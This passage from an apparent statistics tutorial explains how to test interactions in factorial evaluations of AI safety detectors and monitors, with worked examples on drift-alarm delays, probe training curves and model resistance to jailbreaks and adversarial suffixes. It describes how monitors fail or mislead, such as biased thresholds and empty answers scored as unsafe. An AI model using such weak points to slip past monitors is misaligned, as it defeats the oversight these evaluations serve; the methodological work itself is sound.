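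The overall difference between A and B has a standard error of only 0.82, half that of the contrast, because it is the average of the two leads rather than the difference between them. An evaluator therefore needs four times as many runs to measure an interaction as precisely as an overall difference. These figures assume that the runs of A and B are independent. If the detectors share training samples, a paired analysis may be more precise.

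The training budget adds a third factor, two more interactions between pairs of factors, and one among all three:

| Effect | F | Degrees of freedom | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 30.1 | 2, 24 | < 0.0001 |
| Source | 100.0 | 1, 24 | < 0.0001 |
| Training budget | 196.0 | 1, 24 | < 0.0001 |
| Detector × source | 22.6 | 2, 24 | < 0.0001 |
| Detector × training budget | 3.8 | 2, 24 | 0.037 |
| Source × training budget | 1.0 | 1, 24 | 0.33 |
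| Detector × source × training budget | 0.8 | 2, 24 | 0.46 |

The detector × training budget row reflects how much each detector gains from 900 more examples: 7 points for A, 11.5 for B and 9.5 for C. Three rows in the table test whether a detector's advantage depends on the condition. With Holm's correction across those three, the p-value of 0.037 is not significant because it exceeds its threshold of 0.025.

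The last row tests whether the interaction between detector and source changes with the training budget. For A and B, the contrast is 10 points with 100 examples and 11 with 1,000. The difference of 1 point has a standard error of 3.27, so its 95% interval runs from −5.7 to 7.7. The grid has too few runs to show whether the interaction changes with the budget.

### Points, log-odds and crossovers

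Whether there is an interaction can depend on the scale. Suppose that more training examples raise one detector's recall from 50% to 70% and another's from 90% to 97%. The first detector gains more in percentage points (20 versus 7), but the second gains more in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the number of catches divided by the number of misses (1.28 versus 0.85). The second also removes a larger share of its misses (70% versus 40%).

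Both scales are valid. An evaluator who wants to know how many more attacks a company would stop should use percentage points, because every missed attack counts the same. Log-odds may be better for judging whether training works in the same way on both detectors, since a detector at 90% cannot gain 20 points. A claim that one detector "benefits more" from training means little unless the evaluator names the scale.

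Tsandilas and Casiez prove in *The illusory promise of the Aligned Rank Transform* that if the scores depend on only one of two factors, no increasing transformation of the scores can create an interaction between them. Such a transformation can create an interaction when both factors affect the scores, as detectors and sources usually do. Statisticians call an interaction removable if some increasing transformation makes it disappear.

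If A's value is higher than B's in one cell and lower in another, applying the same increasing transformation to every cell value preserves both orders, so it cannot remove the crossover. However, transforming each run's score before averaging can occasionally reverse a close comparison, because the transformation gives extreme runs more or less weight.

### Why one score per cell is not enough

Many published tables give only one score for each detector on each benchmark. The model above has an interaction term for every cell, so without repeated runs it cannot separate the interaction from noise. The Friedman test treats all changes in the detectors' ranking between conditions as noise, so it missed the crossover between A and B in the grid.

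In 1949 John Tukey devised a test for interaction that works with one score per cell. It tests only for interactions proportional to the product of the detector and benchmark main effects, such as gaps between detectors that widen on harder benchmarks. A detector whose average equals the overall mean has a main effect of zero, which makes the product zero, so two such detectors could swap ranks from one benchmark to the next without the test detecting it.

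The missing replicates can be training runs, as in the grid, or individual prompts, as in the example with two sets of 1,000 prompts. Averaging over benchmarks discards both kinds of replicate.

### The Scheirer-Ray-Hare test

Scheirer, Ray and Hare published a rank-based test for factorial designs in 1976. It extends the Kruskal-Wallis test. After ranking all *N* scores together, the evaluator calculates the sum of squares for each effect on the ranks, just as in an ordinary analysis of variance. The statistic for each effect is

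H = SS(effect) / MS(total)

where MS(total) is the variance of all the ranks, equal to *N*(*N* + 1)/12 if there are no ties. The evaluator compares H with a chi-squared distribution with the effect's degrees of freedom.

To apply it to the grid, suppose the three runs in each cell score the cell's mean, 2 points above it and 2 points below it. Ranking the 36 scores gives a sum of squares of 359.3 for the detector × source interaction. The variance of the ranks is 110.6, so H = 3.25 with two degrees of freedom and p = 0.20. The ordinary analysis of variance gave p < 0.0001 for the same interaction.

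An ordinary F test on the same ranks gives F = 15.4 and p = 0.00005, so the use of ranks does not explain the Scheirer-Ray-Hare result. The results differ because the F test divides by the variation between runs within a cell, which is 11.7 on the rank scale, whereas Scheirer-Ray-Hare divides by the total variation, most of which comes from other effects. The training budget alone accounts for 46% of the total. Adding the budget as a factor does not help, because the denominator stays the same.

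The total variance is the right standard of comparison when no factor has any effect, but once one does, H for every other effect shrinks. This makes the test a poor choice for detectors, since sources and training budgets usually have large effects and the evaluator is looking for an interaction. Simulation results differ on how much this matters overall. In 2023, Haiko Lüpsen ranked generalised Kruskal-Wallis and Friedman tests among the best methods for designs with two factors, but Tsandilas and Casiez found severe losses of power whenever more than one effect was present, and the grid shows the same loss.

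A study from outside AI safety shows other ways the test can go wrong. In *DN-Hypo-Pipeline*, Lin, Pan and colleagues (2026) had four language models generate 72 research hypotheses from three well-known papers. Four language models and three human experts scored each hypothesis, for a total of 504 scores. The researchers chose Scheirer-Ray-Hare because the scores were not normally distributed and because, they wrote, the cells were unequal, with 35 scores for one way of generating hypotheses and 7 for the other.

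But the factors in the test were the language model and the paper, not the way of generating ideas. Each of the twelve combinations of model and paper had 42 scores, from six ideas and seven raters, so the cells were equal in size. Unequal cells would have called for more caution, because the sums of squares for different effects then overlap and the test has no special way to correct for that.

The bigger problem is that the test treats all 504 scores as independent, when each idea contributes seven. If the scores for one idea have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 6 × 0.3 = 2.8, and the 42 scores in a cell carry about as much information on its mean as 15 independent ones, so treating them as 42 makes p-values too small. Differences in how strict the raters are have the opposite effect. Because every rater scored every idea, these differences cancel out of the comparisons,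 but they still increase the total variance, which makes p-values too large. It is hard to say which error is larger, but averaging the seven scores for each idea before running the test would have avoided both.

Lin and colleagues found no significant interaction and concluded that the models' relative performance was stable across papers. But the language models differed significantly on every measure, and the papers differed on three of the four. The interaction test loses power under these conditions, so the nonsignificant result is weak evidence of stability.

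### The aligned rank transform

In 1981, W. J. Conover and Ronald Iman proposed ranking the raw scores and running an ordinary analysis of variance on the ranks. This keeps the better denominator but can create an interaction that doesn't exist in the raw scores. The gap in rank between two scores depends on how many other scores lie between them, so the same 5-point lead can span many ranks on one source and few on another. In simulations from 1995 that Tsandilas and Casiez review, the method's rate of false interactions rose as high as 100% as the main effects grew, even with normally distributed data.

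The aligned rank transform (ART) tries to remove the main effects before ranking. Wobbrock, Elkin and colleagues, in *ARTool*, the page for their free software, set out the steps:

1. Subtract the cell's mean from each score to get a residual.
2. Estimate the effect of interest from the means. For an interaction between two factors, this is the mean for the combination, minus the mean for each factor's level, plus the overall mean.
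3. Add the estimated effect to the residual, which gives the aligned score.
4. Rank all the aligned scores together.
5. Run the full analysis of variance on the ranks, but read only the row for the effect used in step 2.

The evaluator repeats all five steps for each effect. A design with three factors has seven effects, so it needs seven separate rankings. As a check, each column of aligned scores should sum to zero.

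In the grid, one of A's runs on human-written data with 100 examples scores 76. The cell's mean is 78, so the residual is −2. The estimated detector × source effect for A on human-written data is 81 − 75.5 − 77.7 + 74.3 = 2.2, and adding the residual gives an aligned score of about 0.2. A run with 1,000 examples that scores 82 gets the same aligned score, because the alignment removes the effect of the budget. The analysis of variance on the 36 ranks gives F = 26.0 for the interaction, slightly higher than the 22.6 from the raw scores.

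These ranks suit the overall test but produce too many false positives in comparisons between particular cells. The same group developed a variant, ART-C, for those comparisons. The evaluator merges the factors to compare into one, so that "A on human-written data" and "B on synthetic data" become two of its levels. The evaluator then aligns the scores for the merged factor, ranks them, and compares pairs of levels within an analysis of variance, with a correction such as Holm's. If the design has no other factors, the alignment subtracts only the overall mean, so ART-C reduces to ranking the raw scores.

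Wobbrock and colleagues argue that ART is needed because the familiar rank tests handle only one factor and simple ranking gives false interactions. *An Aligned Rank Transform Procedure for Multifactor Contrast Tests* (2021), by several of the same researchers, supports their case with simulations of ART-C on 72,000 synthetic data sets. It reports that ART-C did not inflate false positives and had more power than a t-test, a Mann-Whitney test or a signed-rank test.

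### The case against alignment

Tsandilas and Casiez conclude that researchers should stop using ART, mainly because of its alignment step. Subtracting means isolates an effect only if effects add up on the scale of the raw scores, the scatter is the same in every cell, and the scores are continuous. When these assumptions fail, ranking the aligned scores can't correct the error.

In one of their examples, twelve simulated participants complete tasks at four levels of difficulty with three computer interfaces. The completion times are skewed, as such times usually are, and only difficulty affects them. ART gave p-values of 0.0006 for the interface and 0.002 for the interaction. Analyzing the logarithms of the times, the correct method for these data, gave 0.18 and 0.10, and simple ranking gave 0.38 and 0.24. In a second example, with ratings on a five-step scale and no real effects, ART gave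 p-values of 0.001 or less for two main effects. Lüpsen (2016), in *The Aligned Rank Transform and discrete Variables*, had already warned about discrete data. In his later simulations, ART's error rates rose with fewer possible values and with larger samples.

A detector's verdicts have only two possible values, which is the worst case. Suppose that three detectors each read 200 harmful prompts from each of two sources, and treat the verdicts as independent:

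| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, caught | 186 | 184 | 180 |
| Synthetic, caught | 183 | 181 | 177 |

Every detector catches three fewer synthetic prompts than human-written ones, so the interaction is zero, and an ordinary analysis of variance gives F = 0. ART gives F = 27.7 and a p-value of about 10⁻¹². After alignment, a caught prompt has a value of 0.070 for A on human-written prompts and 0.115 for C on synthetic ones, and the values in the other cells fall in between. Ranking spreads these nearly equal values over more than a thousand places, so the average rank is 202.5 for A's catches on human-written prompts and 1,112 for C's on synthetic ones.

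Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the data each side simulated. Most of the simulations that support ART used continuous scores with additive effects and equal variance, and Tsandilas and Casiez agree that ART works for such data. Wobbrock and colleagues claimed in 2011 that the response could also be ordinal, but later simulations found some of the worst errors with ordinal data. They do not seem to have published a reply, and their page, last updated in October 2024, does not address the criticism.

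ART is less risky for F1 scores from repeated training runs, because these are close to continuous. It may even be useful when an occasional run fails and produces an outlier. But scores near 100% vary less between runs than scores near 70%, and unequal scatter is another condition under which ART mixes one effect with another. An evaluator can't easily check for this with three runs per cell.

Tsandilas and Casiez prefer ordinary models suited to the data and, failing that, the inverse normal transformation. This replaces each rank with the value a normal distribution would have at that position, Φ⁻¹((rank − 0.5)/*N*), so the highest of 36 scores becomes 2.2. A blog post, *Don't do the Wilcoxon* (2015), recommends the same approach because the transformed scores can go into any standard model, whereas the classic rank tests cannot be extended to more complicated designs. The transformation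 still changes the scale, however, and Tsandilas and Casiez found that all the methods they tested performed poorly on interactions when several main effects were present.

Rank-based factorial tests are probably rare in research on detectors, because published safety work seldom uses statistical tests at all. ART is common in human-computer interaction research, and its 2011 paper was cited about 680 times in 2025.

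### Permutation tests

A permutation test doesn't assume a normal distribution and can keep the scores in points, but it is hard to decide what to shuffle. Shuffling scores freely among the cells removes the main effects along with the interaction, so it tests the hypothesis that neither the detector nor the condition has any effect.

David Freedman and David Lane published a solution in 1983. To test the detector × source interaction in the grid, the evaluator would fit a model with every other effect and keep the fitted values and residuals. They would then shuffle the residuals, add them back to the fitted values, fit the full model to these artificial scores and record F for the interaction. After perhaps 9,999 shuffles, the p-value is the share of F values, including the original, that are at least as large as the original. The artificial scores keep the main effects but contain no interaction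 except by chance.

The result is approximate because the residuals are estimates of the true errors. The method also assumes that a residual from one cell was equally likely to occur in any other, so it does not correct for residuals that vary more in some cells than in others. If several scores share a training sample or a base request, the evaluator has to shuffle them as a group.

Two fixed detectors allow a simpler test. For each prompt, the evaluator records +1 if only A catches it, −1 if only B does and 0 otherwise, then shuffles the source labels among the prompts. Taking the difference between the detectors removes the source's main effect, and shuffling leaves A's overall lead unchanged. For the two sets of 1,000 prompts, this gives a p-value of about 0.004, the same as the earlier calculation.

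### Mixed-effects logistic regression

Logistic regression models each verdict directly. Norman Breslow and David Clayton described a practical way to fit it with random effects in 1993. For harmful prompts, a suitable model is

log-odds(detector *d* catches prompt *i* from source *s*) = μ + α*_d* + *v_s* + *w_ds* + *u_i*

Here α*_d* is the detector's effect, *v_s* is how easy the source is, *w_ds* is how much better or worse the detector does on that source than expected from its average, and *u_i* is how easy the prompt is. The model treats *v*, *w* and *u* as random draws from normal distributions and estimates how widely each varies. Benign prompts need a separate model or their own terms, because flagging one is an error.

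The interaction is now measured by a single quantity, the standard deviation of *w*, instead of a list of contrasts. If it is zero, every detector's advantage is the same on every source. This form suits claims about new sources. If A's lead over B varies between sources with a standard deviation of 0.7 in log-odds, that variation alone gives A's average lead a standard error of 0.7/√17 = 0.17 with 17 sources and 0.49 with two.

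Two sources are also far too few to estimate how widely sources vary, so for data like the grid's, the evaluator should treat the source as a fixed factor and limit the claim to those two sources. Small samples cause other problems too. Mandujano Reyes found that software fitting a linear mixed model to weakly clustered right-or-wrong scores could estimate the variation between clusters as zero and so ignore the clustering without warning. If a detector catches every prompt from a source treated as fixed, its log-odds for that source are infinite and the estimates become unreliable.

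Logistic regression tests for an interaction in log-odds, so the test could show no interaction even when one detector's lead over the other, in percentage points, changes a lot between conditions. The evaluator can convert the model's predictions back into recall and report the contrast in both log-odds and recall. F1 and AUROC are calculated across a set of prompts rather than for each prompt, so the options for those scores are analysis of variance on the training runs, a permutation test and a bootstrap.

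### Finding where the gap changes

A significant interaction among three or more detectors does not show which of them respond differently. Two kinds of follow-up help. A simple effect is the gap between two detectors in one condition. An interaction contrast is the difference between two simple effects. For the grid, averaged over training budgets:

| Pair | Gap on human-written data | Gap on synthetic data | Interaction contrast | p for the contrast |
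|---|---|---|---|---|
| A − B | 4.0 | −6.5 | 10.5 | < 0.0001 |
| A − C | 6.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.14 |
| B − C | 2.0 | 10.0 | −8.0 | < 0.0001 |

B loses only half a point on synthetic data, while A loses 11 points and C loses 8.5.

To claim a crossover, the evaluator must show that both simple effects are significant and in opposite directions. A significant contrast is not enough, because a lead that shrinks from 12 points to 2 also produces one. Each gap in the table has a standard error of 1.15 points, so A's lead on human-written data (p = 0.002) and B's lead on synthetic data (p < 0.0001) are both significant. The evaluator doesn't need to correct for testing twice, because the claim requires both effects to be significant. The crossover applies to the average over the two training budgets. At the 1,000-example budget, A's lead on human-written data is 2 points with a standard error of 1.63,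 which is not significant.

In *Legal RAG Bench*, Butler and Butler (2026) carry out the whole sequence on yes-or-no scores. Their benchmark tests systems that answer legal questions by retrieving passages with an embedding model and passing them to a language model. They ran all six combinations of three embedding models and two language models on the same 100 questions. One measure was groundedness, meaning whether the retrieved passages support the answer.

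They used ordinary linear regression on the 0-or-1 scores, with a separate term for each question and standard errors that allow for dependence among answers to the same question. This keeps the results in percentage points and avoids the infinite log-odds that logistic regression can produce. The same method would suit detectors that read the same prompts. When each prompt belongs to one source, the prompt terms absorb the source's main effect, but the detector × source interaction can still be estimated.

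The overall test found an interaction for groundedness (p = 0.017) but not for correctness (p = 0.96). The simple effects of switching from Gemini 3.1 Pro to GPT-5.2 were:

| Embedding model | Change in groundedness (points) | Standard error | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text Embedding 3 Large | −9.0 | 4.2 | 0.031 |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | −10.0 | 4.8 | 0.038 |
| Kanon 2 Embedder | +2.0 | 2.7 | 0.459 |

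The contrasts between Kanon 2 and the other two embedding models are 11 points (p = 0.033) and 12 points (p = 0.017), and the contrast between those other two is 1 point. Holm's correction for three contrasts would require the smallest p-value to be at most 0.0167, and 0.017 is slightly above that. But with only three embedding models, the significant overall test limits false positives, so reporting the contrasts uncorrected is defensible. The evidence is modest, and the researchers founded the company that makes Kanon 2.

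The estimates suggest a crossover, with GPT-5.2 ahead when it uses Kanon 2 and behind otherwise, but the 2-point lead is well within its margin of error. GPT-5.2 may still be behind with Kanon 2, but by less. In that case the interaction could be removable, because both language models score at least 95% on groundedness with Kanon 2, which leaves little room for a gap.

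## What factorial studies of safety detectors have found

A significant interaction can be too small to matter, so factorial studies usually also report what percentage of the variation in scores each factor explains. These percentages are easy to misread because they depend on the study's design and on noise as well as on the effects.

### Shares of variance

The usual measure is eta squared (η²), an effect's sum of squares divided by the total sum of squares. For the invented grid of detectors A, B and C, the values are:

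| Effect | Sum of squares | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Training budget | 784.0 | 45.0% |
| Source | 400.0 | 23.0% |
| Detector | 240.5 | 13.8% |
| Detector × source | 180.5 | 10.4% |
| All other interactions | 41.0 | 2.4% |
| Variation between training runs | 96.0 | 5.5% |

The detector × source interaction explains only 10% of the variance, even though it reverses the order of A and B. The share is low partly because the evaluator also varied the training budget, which had a large effect and increased the total variance. If we keep only the cells with 1,000 training examples, the share rises to 24%, while the interaction contrast between A and B barely changes (11 points instead of 10.5). Shares of variance from studies that varied different factors are therefore not comparable.

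Factors explain much smaller shares of the variance when answers are scored yes or no. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six language models on four safety benchmarks, either directly or through one of three scaffolds (programs that wrap a model in extra steps). The study measured the behavior of language models, not the performance of detectors. Across about 60,000 scored answers, the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variance and the scaffold explained 0.5%.

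The scaffold accounts for a very small share of the variance, but one scaffold, map-reduce, lowered the rate of safe answers by 7.3 points. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, sends them to separate model calls and combines the answers. The other scaffolds each lowered the rate by 0.8 points. A rough calculation shows why the share is small. If 75% of answers are safe, a single yes-or-no score has a variance of 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Four conditions that change the rate by 0, −0.8, −0.8 and −7.3 points have a variance of only 0.0009, or 0.5% of that. Most of the variance in single verdicts is between prompts within a cell, so even a large effect accounts for a small share.

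A main effect can also be small because a condition shifts models' scores in opposite directions. On a benchmark of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the map-reduce scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. These changes largely cancel in the scaffold's average effect and appear only in the interaction between scaffold and model.

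Some of the map-reduce effect probably comes from the question format. The scaffold dropped the answer options from most of the partial questions. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that removing the options from otherwise identical items changed scores by about 5 to 20 points on most benchmarks. The two formats also used different scoring methods, so that gap doesn't isolate the effect of the wording. Claude Opus 4.6 helped build the test software and was one of the six models tested, which is another reason to want an independent replication.

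### The noise floor

An interaction's estimated share is almost never zero, even when no interaction exists. Noise makes each cell's average a little higher or lower than the main effects predict, and the analysis counts these deviations as interaction. On average, each degree of freedom of the interaction picks up one unit of the variance within cells. The expected contribution of noise to the share is therefore

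(degrees of freedom of the interaction × variance within cells) / total sum of squares.

In the grid, this is 2 × 4 / 1,742, or about 0.5 percentage points of the 10.4%. Subtracting it leaves 9.9%. Statisticians call this corrected share epsilon squared.

Noise matters much more when there are few replicates. In a design with four detectors and five conditions, the interaction has 12 degrees of freedom. If neither factor has any effect, noise alone gives the interaction an average share of 12/39, or 31%, of the total sum of squares with two runs per cell, and 1.5% with 40 runs per cell.

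A table with only one recall per cell can't show how much recall varies within a cell, so sampling noise can't be subtracted from the interaction. Suppose four detectors have true recalls near 80% on five attack families, with a standard deviation of 3 points between detectors and 6 points between attacks, and no interaction. If each recall comes from 50 independent prompts, noise alone makes the interaction appear to account for about 25% of the variance in the table. With 500 prompts per cell, that share falls to about 4%.

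An evaluator who knows how many prompts lie behind each recall can estimate this floor by simulation:

1. Fit a model in which the log-odds of each recall is the sum of a detector effect and an attack effect, with no interaction term.
2. Use the fitted probabilities to draw an artificial number of catches for each cell, keeping the real number of prompts.
3. Calculate the interaction's share in the artificial table.
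4. Repeat this perhaps 1,000 times and compare the observed share with the simulated ones.

Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, used this kind of simulation to study whether some language models resist certain attacks better than others. Like Gringras, they measured language models, not detectors. They found a real interaction between model and attack on HarmBench. On a second dataset, they attributed 84% of a widely quoted share to sampling noise.

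Two models can swap ranks from one attack to another even when neither is better suited to particular attacks. A simulation without any such differences produced these rank inversions more often than they occurred in the real data. Researchers have read inversions as evidence that different models suit different attacks, but the number of inversions in a table of results is poor evidence of an interaction unless the evaluator also knows how many chance would produce.

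The simulation works in log-odds, so its result can differ from that of a test in percentage points. The real noise floor can also be higher than the simulated one if a cell contains many versions of a few requests.

### Four detectors and five kinds of shift

Leong ran one of the few large factorial experiments on detectors. It tested how quickly a monitor raises an alarm after deployment, when users start sending new kinds of prompts that nobody has labelled yet. The monitor raises the alarm when the distribution of the detector's scores changes. In each test, the detector scored 500 benign prompts followed by 300 prompts of a new kind, and Leong measured the delay as the number of new prompts before the alarm.

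The design crossed four detectors with five kinds of new prompt, or shifts. Each of these 20 cells had 40 streams, made from 20 random seeds and two window sizes (the monitor compared either the latest 100 or the latest 200 scores with an equal number from the start of the stream). The mean delays were:

| Shift | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded prompts | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
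| Singlish | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
| Long contexts | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
| Public jailbreaks | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
| Adversarial suffixes | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

The detector explained 24.8% of the variance in delay, the shift 23.9%, and their interaction 18.6%. A Freedman-Lane permutation test gave p < 0.0002 for all three.

Monitoring DeBERTa gave faster alarms than monitoring Llama Guard or ShieldGemma on the first four shifts but slower ones on adversarial suffixes, a pattern Leong describes as a crossover. The reversal seems real for DeBERTa, whose delay on suffixes has a 95% interval of 33 to 40 prompts, compared with 26 to 30 for Llama Guard. It does not extend to small fine-tuned detectors in general, because Text-Moderation, which has the same architecture and size as DeBERTa, gave faster alarms than both larger detectors on all five shifts. When Leong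 compared the two small detectors as a group with the two large ones on suffixes, the difference was not significant (p = 0.077 after Holm's correction for eight comparisons chosen after the results were available).

The size of the interaction is less certain. Its share was 25.8% in an initial run with five seeds, the largest of the three, but fell to 18.6% with 20 seeds, the smallest. Leong attributes the drop to small-sample noise. By the formula above, the noise floor's expected contribution is about 2.5 points with five seeds and 0.6 points with 20, which explains only about 2 of the 7 points. The rest could easily be chance variation between seeds, which can push the estimate in either direction.

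More seeds would not remove the study's other sources of uncertainty. Each seed builds a new stream from the same prompts, which each trained detector scored only once. Variation across seeds shows how much the delay depends on the particular stream, but not how much it would change with a retrained detector or new prompts. All 20 seeds also share one alarm threshold for each detector and window size, set from only 50 benign streams. If a threshold happens to be too high, it delays every alarm that uses it, and the analysis attributes the delay to the detector.

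The thresholds were unequal in practice. The monitor raised false alarms on 9.5% of benign control streams for DeBERTa but only 3.0% for Llama Guard. Some of DeBERTa's speed may therefore come from an easier threshold to cross, much as a detector can gain recall by flagging more benign prompts.

The prompts are also imperfect examples of the shifts. The new prompts were mostly harmful and the earlier ones benign, so the arrival of harmful content could have triggered an alarm as easily as a change in its form. The software cut every prompt to 1,000 characters, which removed the harmful passage from 200 of the 300 long-context prompts. In a manual check, 14% to 20% of the reworded prompts and 20% to 30% of the Singlish ones were refusals by the language model that was supposed to write them. Removing the identifiable refusals from the reworded prompts made little difference in a small follow-up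 test, but Leong did not report a similar test for Singlish.

### What to do with missing delays

The shares above come from 694 of the 800 streams. Leong excluded 68 because the alarm went off before the new prompts arrived, and another 38 because the monitor also raised an alarm on a paired control stream containing only benign prompts. These exclusions removed 24% of the streams with adversarial suffixes and between 7% and 15% of the others. DeBERTa lost 13 of its 40 suffix streams, and this is the cell where the crossover occurs.

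To see how much the exclusions mattered, Leong filled in a long delay for all 106 streams, using the longest observed delay, twice that delay, or the length of the stream. The interaction's share dropped to between 2% and 3%, and the residual rose above 90%.

This result is weak evidence about the true interaction. The observed delays average about 43 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 26. If all 106 excluded streams were assigned a delay of 300 prompts, the gap between the imputed and observed delays would alone account for more than 90% of the total variation. Most cells had both excluded and retained streams, so nearly all of that variation would fall within cells and increase the residual.

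The long delays filled in for the excluded streams also misrepresent what happened. They would be reasonable guesses if the monitor had missed the shift, but every stream with new prompts eventually set off an alarm. Streams were excluded because an alarm came too early or because a control stream that should have stayed quiet set one off. Leong therefore calls the calculation a stress test, not an estimate of the missing delays.

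An evaluator could check the exclusions better. The 38 streams with a false alarm only on the control have a known delay, so the evaluator could put them back and analyse 732 streams. The remaining 68 have no meaningful delay, but the evaluator could analyse early alarms as a separate yes-or-no outcome. That would show whether a detector with short delays also produces more false alarms, which a single average delay can't show. Until someone does this, the interaction's share and the crossover are best treated as findings about streams without false alarms.

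### Empty answers and false budget effects

Missing data can also create an interaction. Leong got no valid scores from the three reasoning models at a cap of 16 output tokens because they used all 16 on hidden reasoning. With a cap of 500 tokens, o3 and o4-mini answered all 100 prompts and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 99. All three separated harmful from benign prompts with an AUROC of 1.0.

Leong's software recorded an empty answer as 1.0, the most unsafe score, so in an early screen with the 16-token cap, 12 of 31 models seemed to rate every prompt, harmful or benign, as unsafe. Leong first suspected that the models' training had made them overcautious, and found the cause only after looking at the empty responses.

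A hypothetical example shows how much the default matters. Suppose a test set has 50 harmful and 50 benign prompts. An ordinary detector has an F1 of 90% at caps of both 16 and 500 tokens, while a reasoning detector is perfect at 500 but returns nothing at 16.

| Default for an empty answer | Reasoning detector's F1 at 16 tokens | Its F1 at 500 tokens | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 66.7% | 100% | 33.3 points |
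| Safe | 0% | 100% | 100 points |

With either default, the ordinary detector leads at 16 tokens and trails at 500, so the evaluator sees a crossover. But the size of the interaction depends on which default a programmer chose. If the evaluator measured only recall and the default was "unsafe", the reasoning detector would score 100% at both caps, and the cap's apparent effect would disappear. The default scores are also identical, so they lower the average variation within cells and make an F test look more convincing.

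The budget does have a real effect here, since a detector that returns nothing is useless, but the F1 scores don't measure it.

Intermediate caps can be more misleading, because the chance of an empty answer depends on the prompt. At 80 tokens, Leong's fitted curves for o3 imply that almost all benign prompts receive valid scores, but in the tests only about 13% of harmful prompts with an adversarial suffix did. If empty answers counted as unsafe, o3 would look almost perfect at this cap, because nearly all the empty answers would come from attacks. If they counted as safe, its recall would be at most about 13%. Dropping them would also be misleading, because recall would then describe only the few attacks that o3 could assess within the cap.

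The evaluator should report the share of valid answers in each cell as a separate outcome and count empty answers as failures. A larger token cap doesn't always produce valid answers. When Leong retested ten models with a cap of at least 200 tokens, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini still gave no valid score for any of the ten adversarial prompts.

### How much data a probe needs

Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, used a factorial design to study how the amount of training data affects activation probes. The probes monitored three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Four language models generated the training data, using either a general prompt or a detailed one that described the kinds of conversation in the evaluation. The probes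 read the activations of four other models and trained on 10 to 590 examples. The study measured the probes' AUROC on fourteen evaluation sets, each covering one concept.

For each combination, Checkervarty fitted a learning curve:

AUROC = *L* + (*U* − *L*) / (1 + (*m*/*n*)*ᵏ*)

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *L* is the starting level, *U* is the level the curve approaches and *k* is its steepness. The main outcome is *m*, the number of examples that produces half of the total gain. On the largest probe model, Gemma-3-27B-IT, the median *m* was 22 examples for the high-stakes and harmful concepts and 164 for instruction following.

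The evaluation set, including the concept it belongs to, explained 42% to 45% of the variance in the logarithm of *m*. The generator, the probe model and the level of detail in the prompt together explained less than 10%.

Each share is given as a range because the design is unbalanced. Checkervarty used a sequential analysis of variance, which adds the factors one at a time and credits each only with variation that the earlier ones have not explained. The order makes no difference in a balanced design, but it can in an unbalanced one. If one generator had lost most of its instruction-following curves, for example, its remaining curves would come mainly from concepts that need few examples, and the generator would look efficient if it entered the analysis before the evaluation set. Checkervarty therefore entered each factor once first and once last. The generator's share was 3% when it came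 first and 5% when it came last, so the order hardly matters here.

Checkervarty excluded curves that gained less than 0.02 in AUROC because they had no meaningful halfway point. This left 383 of the full design's 448 curves in the analysis. It also made the analysis unbalanced, because it removed 48 of the 192 instruction-following curves (25%) but only 17 of the 256 others (7%).

Many of the flat instruction-following curves came from probes that never did much better than chance, either because they needed more than 590 examples or because they could not learn from that data at all. Leaving them out probably makes instruction following look less demanding than it is, and it removes some of the worst failures of particular generators and prompts. On one evaluation set for unjustified refusals, all four generators produced flat curves on Gemma with the general prompt, while some curves rose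 with the detailed prompt. This is strong evidence that the prompt matters, but it could not contribute to the prompt's share because the flat curves were left out.

An evaluator could avoid this by first analysing which curves rise at all and then how quickly they rise. Another option is a survival model, which can account for a probe that needed more than 590 examples without requiring an exact number. Giving every flat curve the same large value would repeat the problem with the missing delays.

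### When the best generator changes

The generator's small share of the variance is an average over all the concepts, and Checkervarty's analysis contains no interaction terms. The main effects leave 51% of the variance unexplained. Random variation between training samples accounts for an estimated 22 percentage points of this, and the other 29 include any interactions. Among the instruction-following curves, the generator explains 22% to 25% of the variance, about as much as the evaluation set does. Among the other curves, it explains 4%. The generator's importance therefore seems to depend on the concept.

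The best generator also depends on the concept and the training budget. With detailed prompts on Gemma, the mean AUROCs for 80 and 590 training examples were:

| Generator | High-stakes, 80 | High-stakes, 590 | Harmful, 80 | Harmful, 590 | Instruction, 80 | Instruction, 590 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.925 | 0.948 | 0.802 | 0.857 | 0.803 | 0.879 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.913 | 0.928 | 0.888 | 0.907 | 0.724 | 0.932 |
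| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.919 | 0.926 | 0.867 | 0.896 | 0.695 | 0.841 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0.911 | 0.931 | 0.892 | 0.905 | 0.602 | 0.710 |

Data from Llama produced the best probes for high-stakes situations and the worst for harmful replies. For instruction following, Llama led DeepSeek by 0.079 with 80 training examples, but DeepSeek led by 0.053 with 590. An evaluator who compared the generators on only one concept, with one number of training examples, could easily recommend the wrong generator for another use.

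These differences are larger than the variation between samples. Checkervarty drew eight training samples for most training-set sizes, and the standard error of the change in AUROC between consecutive sizes was about 0.005 to 0.01. But each generator wrote only one set of 600 examples for each concept and prompt. Eight samples of 590 from those 600 are nearly identical, so they can't show how much a second set from the same generator would differ. The four probe models also trained on the same generated examples, so the 383 curves contain far fewer than 383 independent observations about generators.

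The estimate of random variation is also rough. In a smaller analysis of 29 curves, it came to 43% of the total variance, although only 36% was unexplained. Random variation is part of the unexplained variance and can't exceed it, so the 22-point estimate in the main analysis may also be off by a fair amount.

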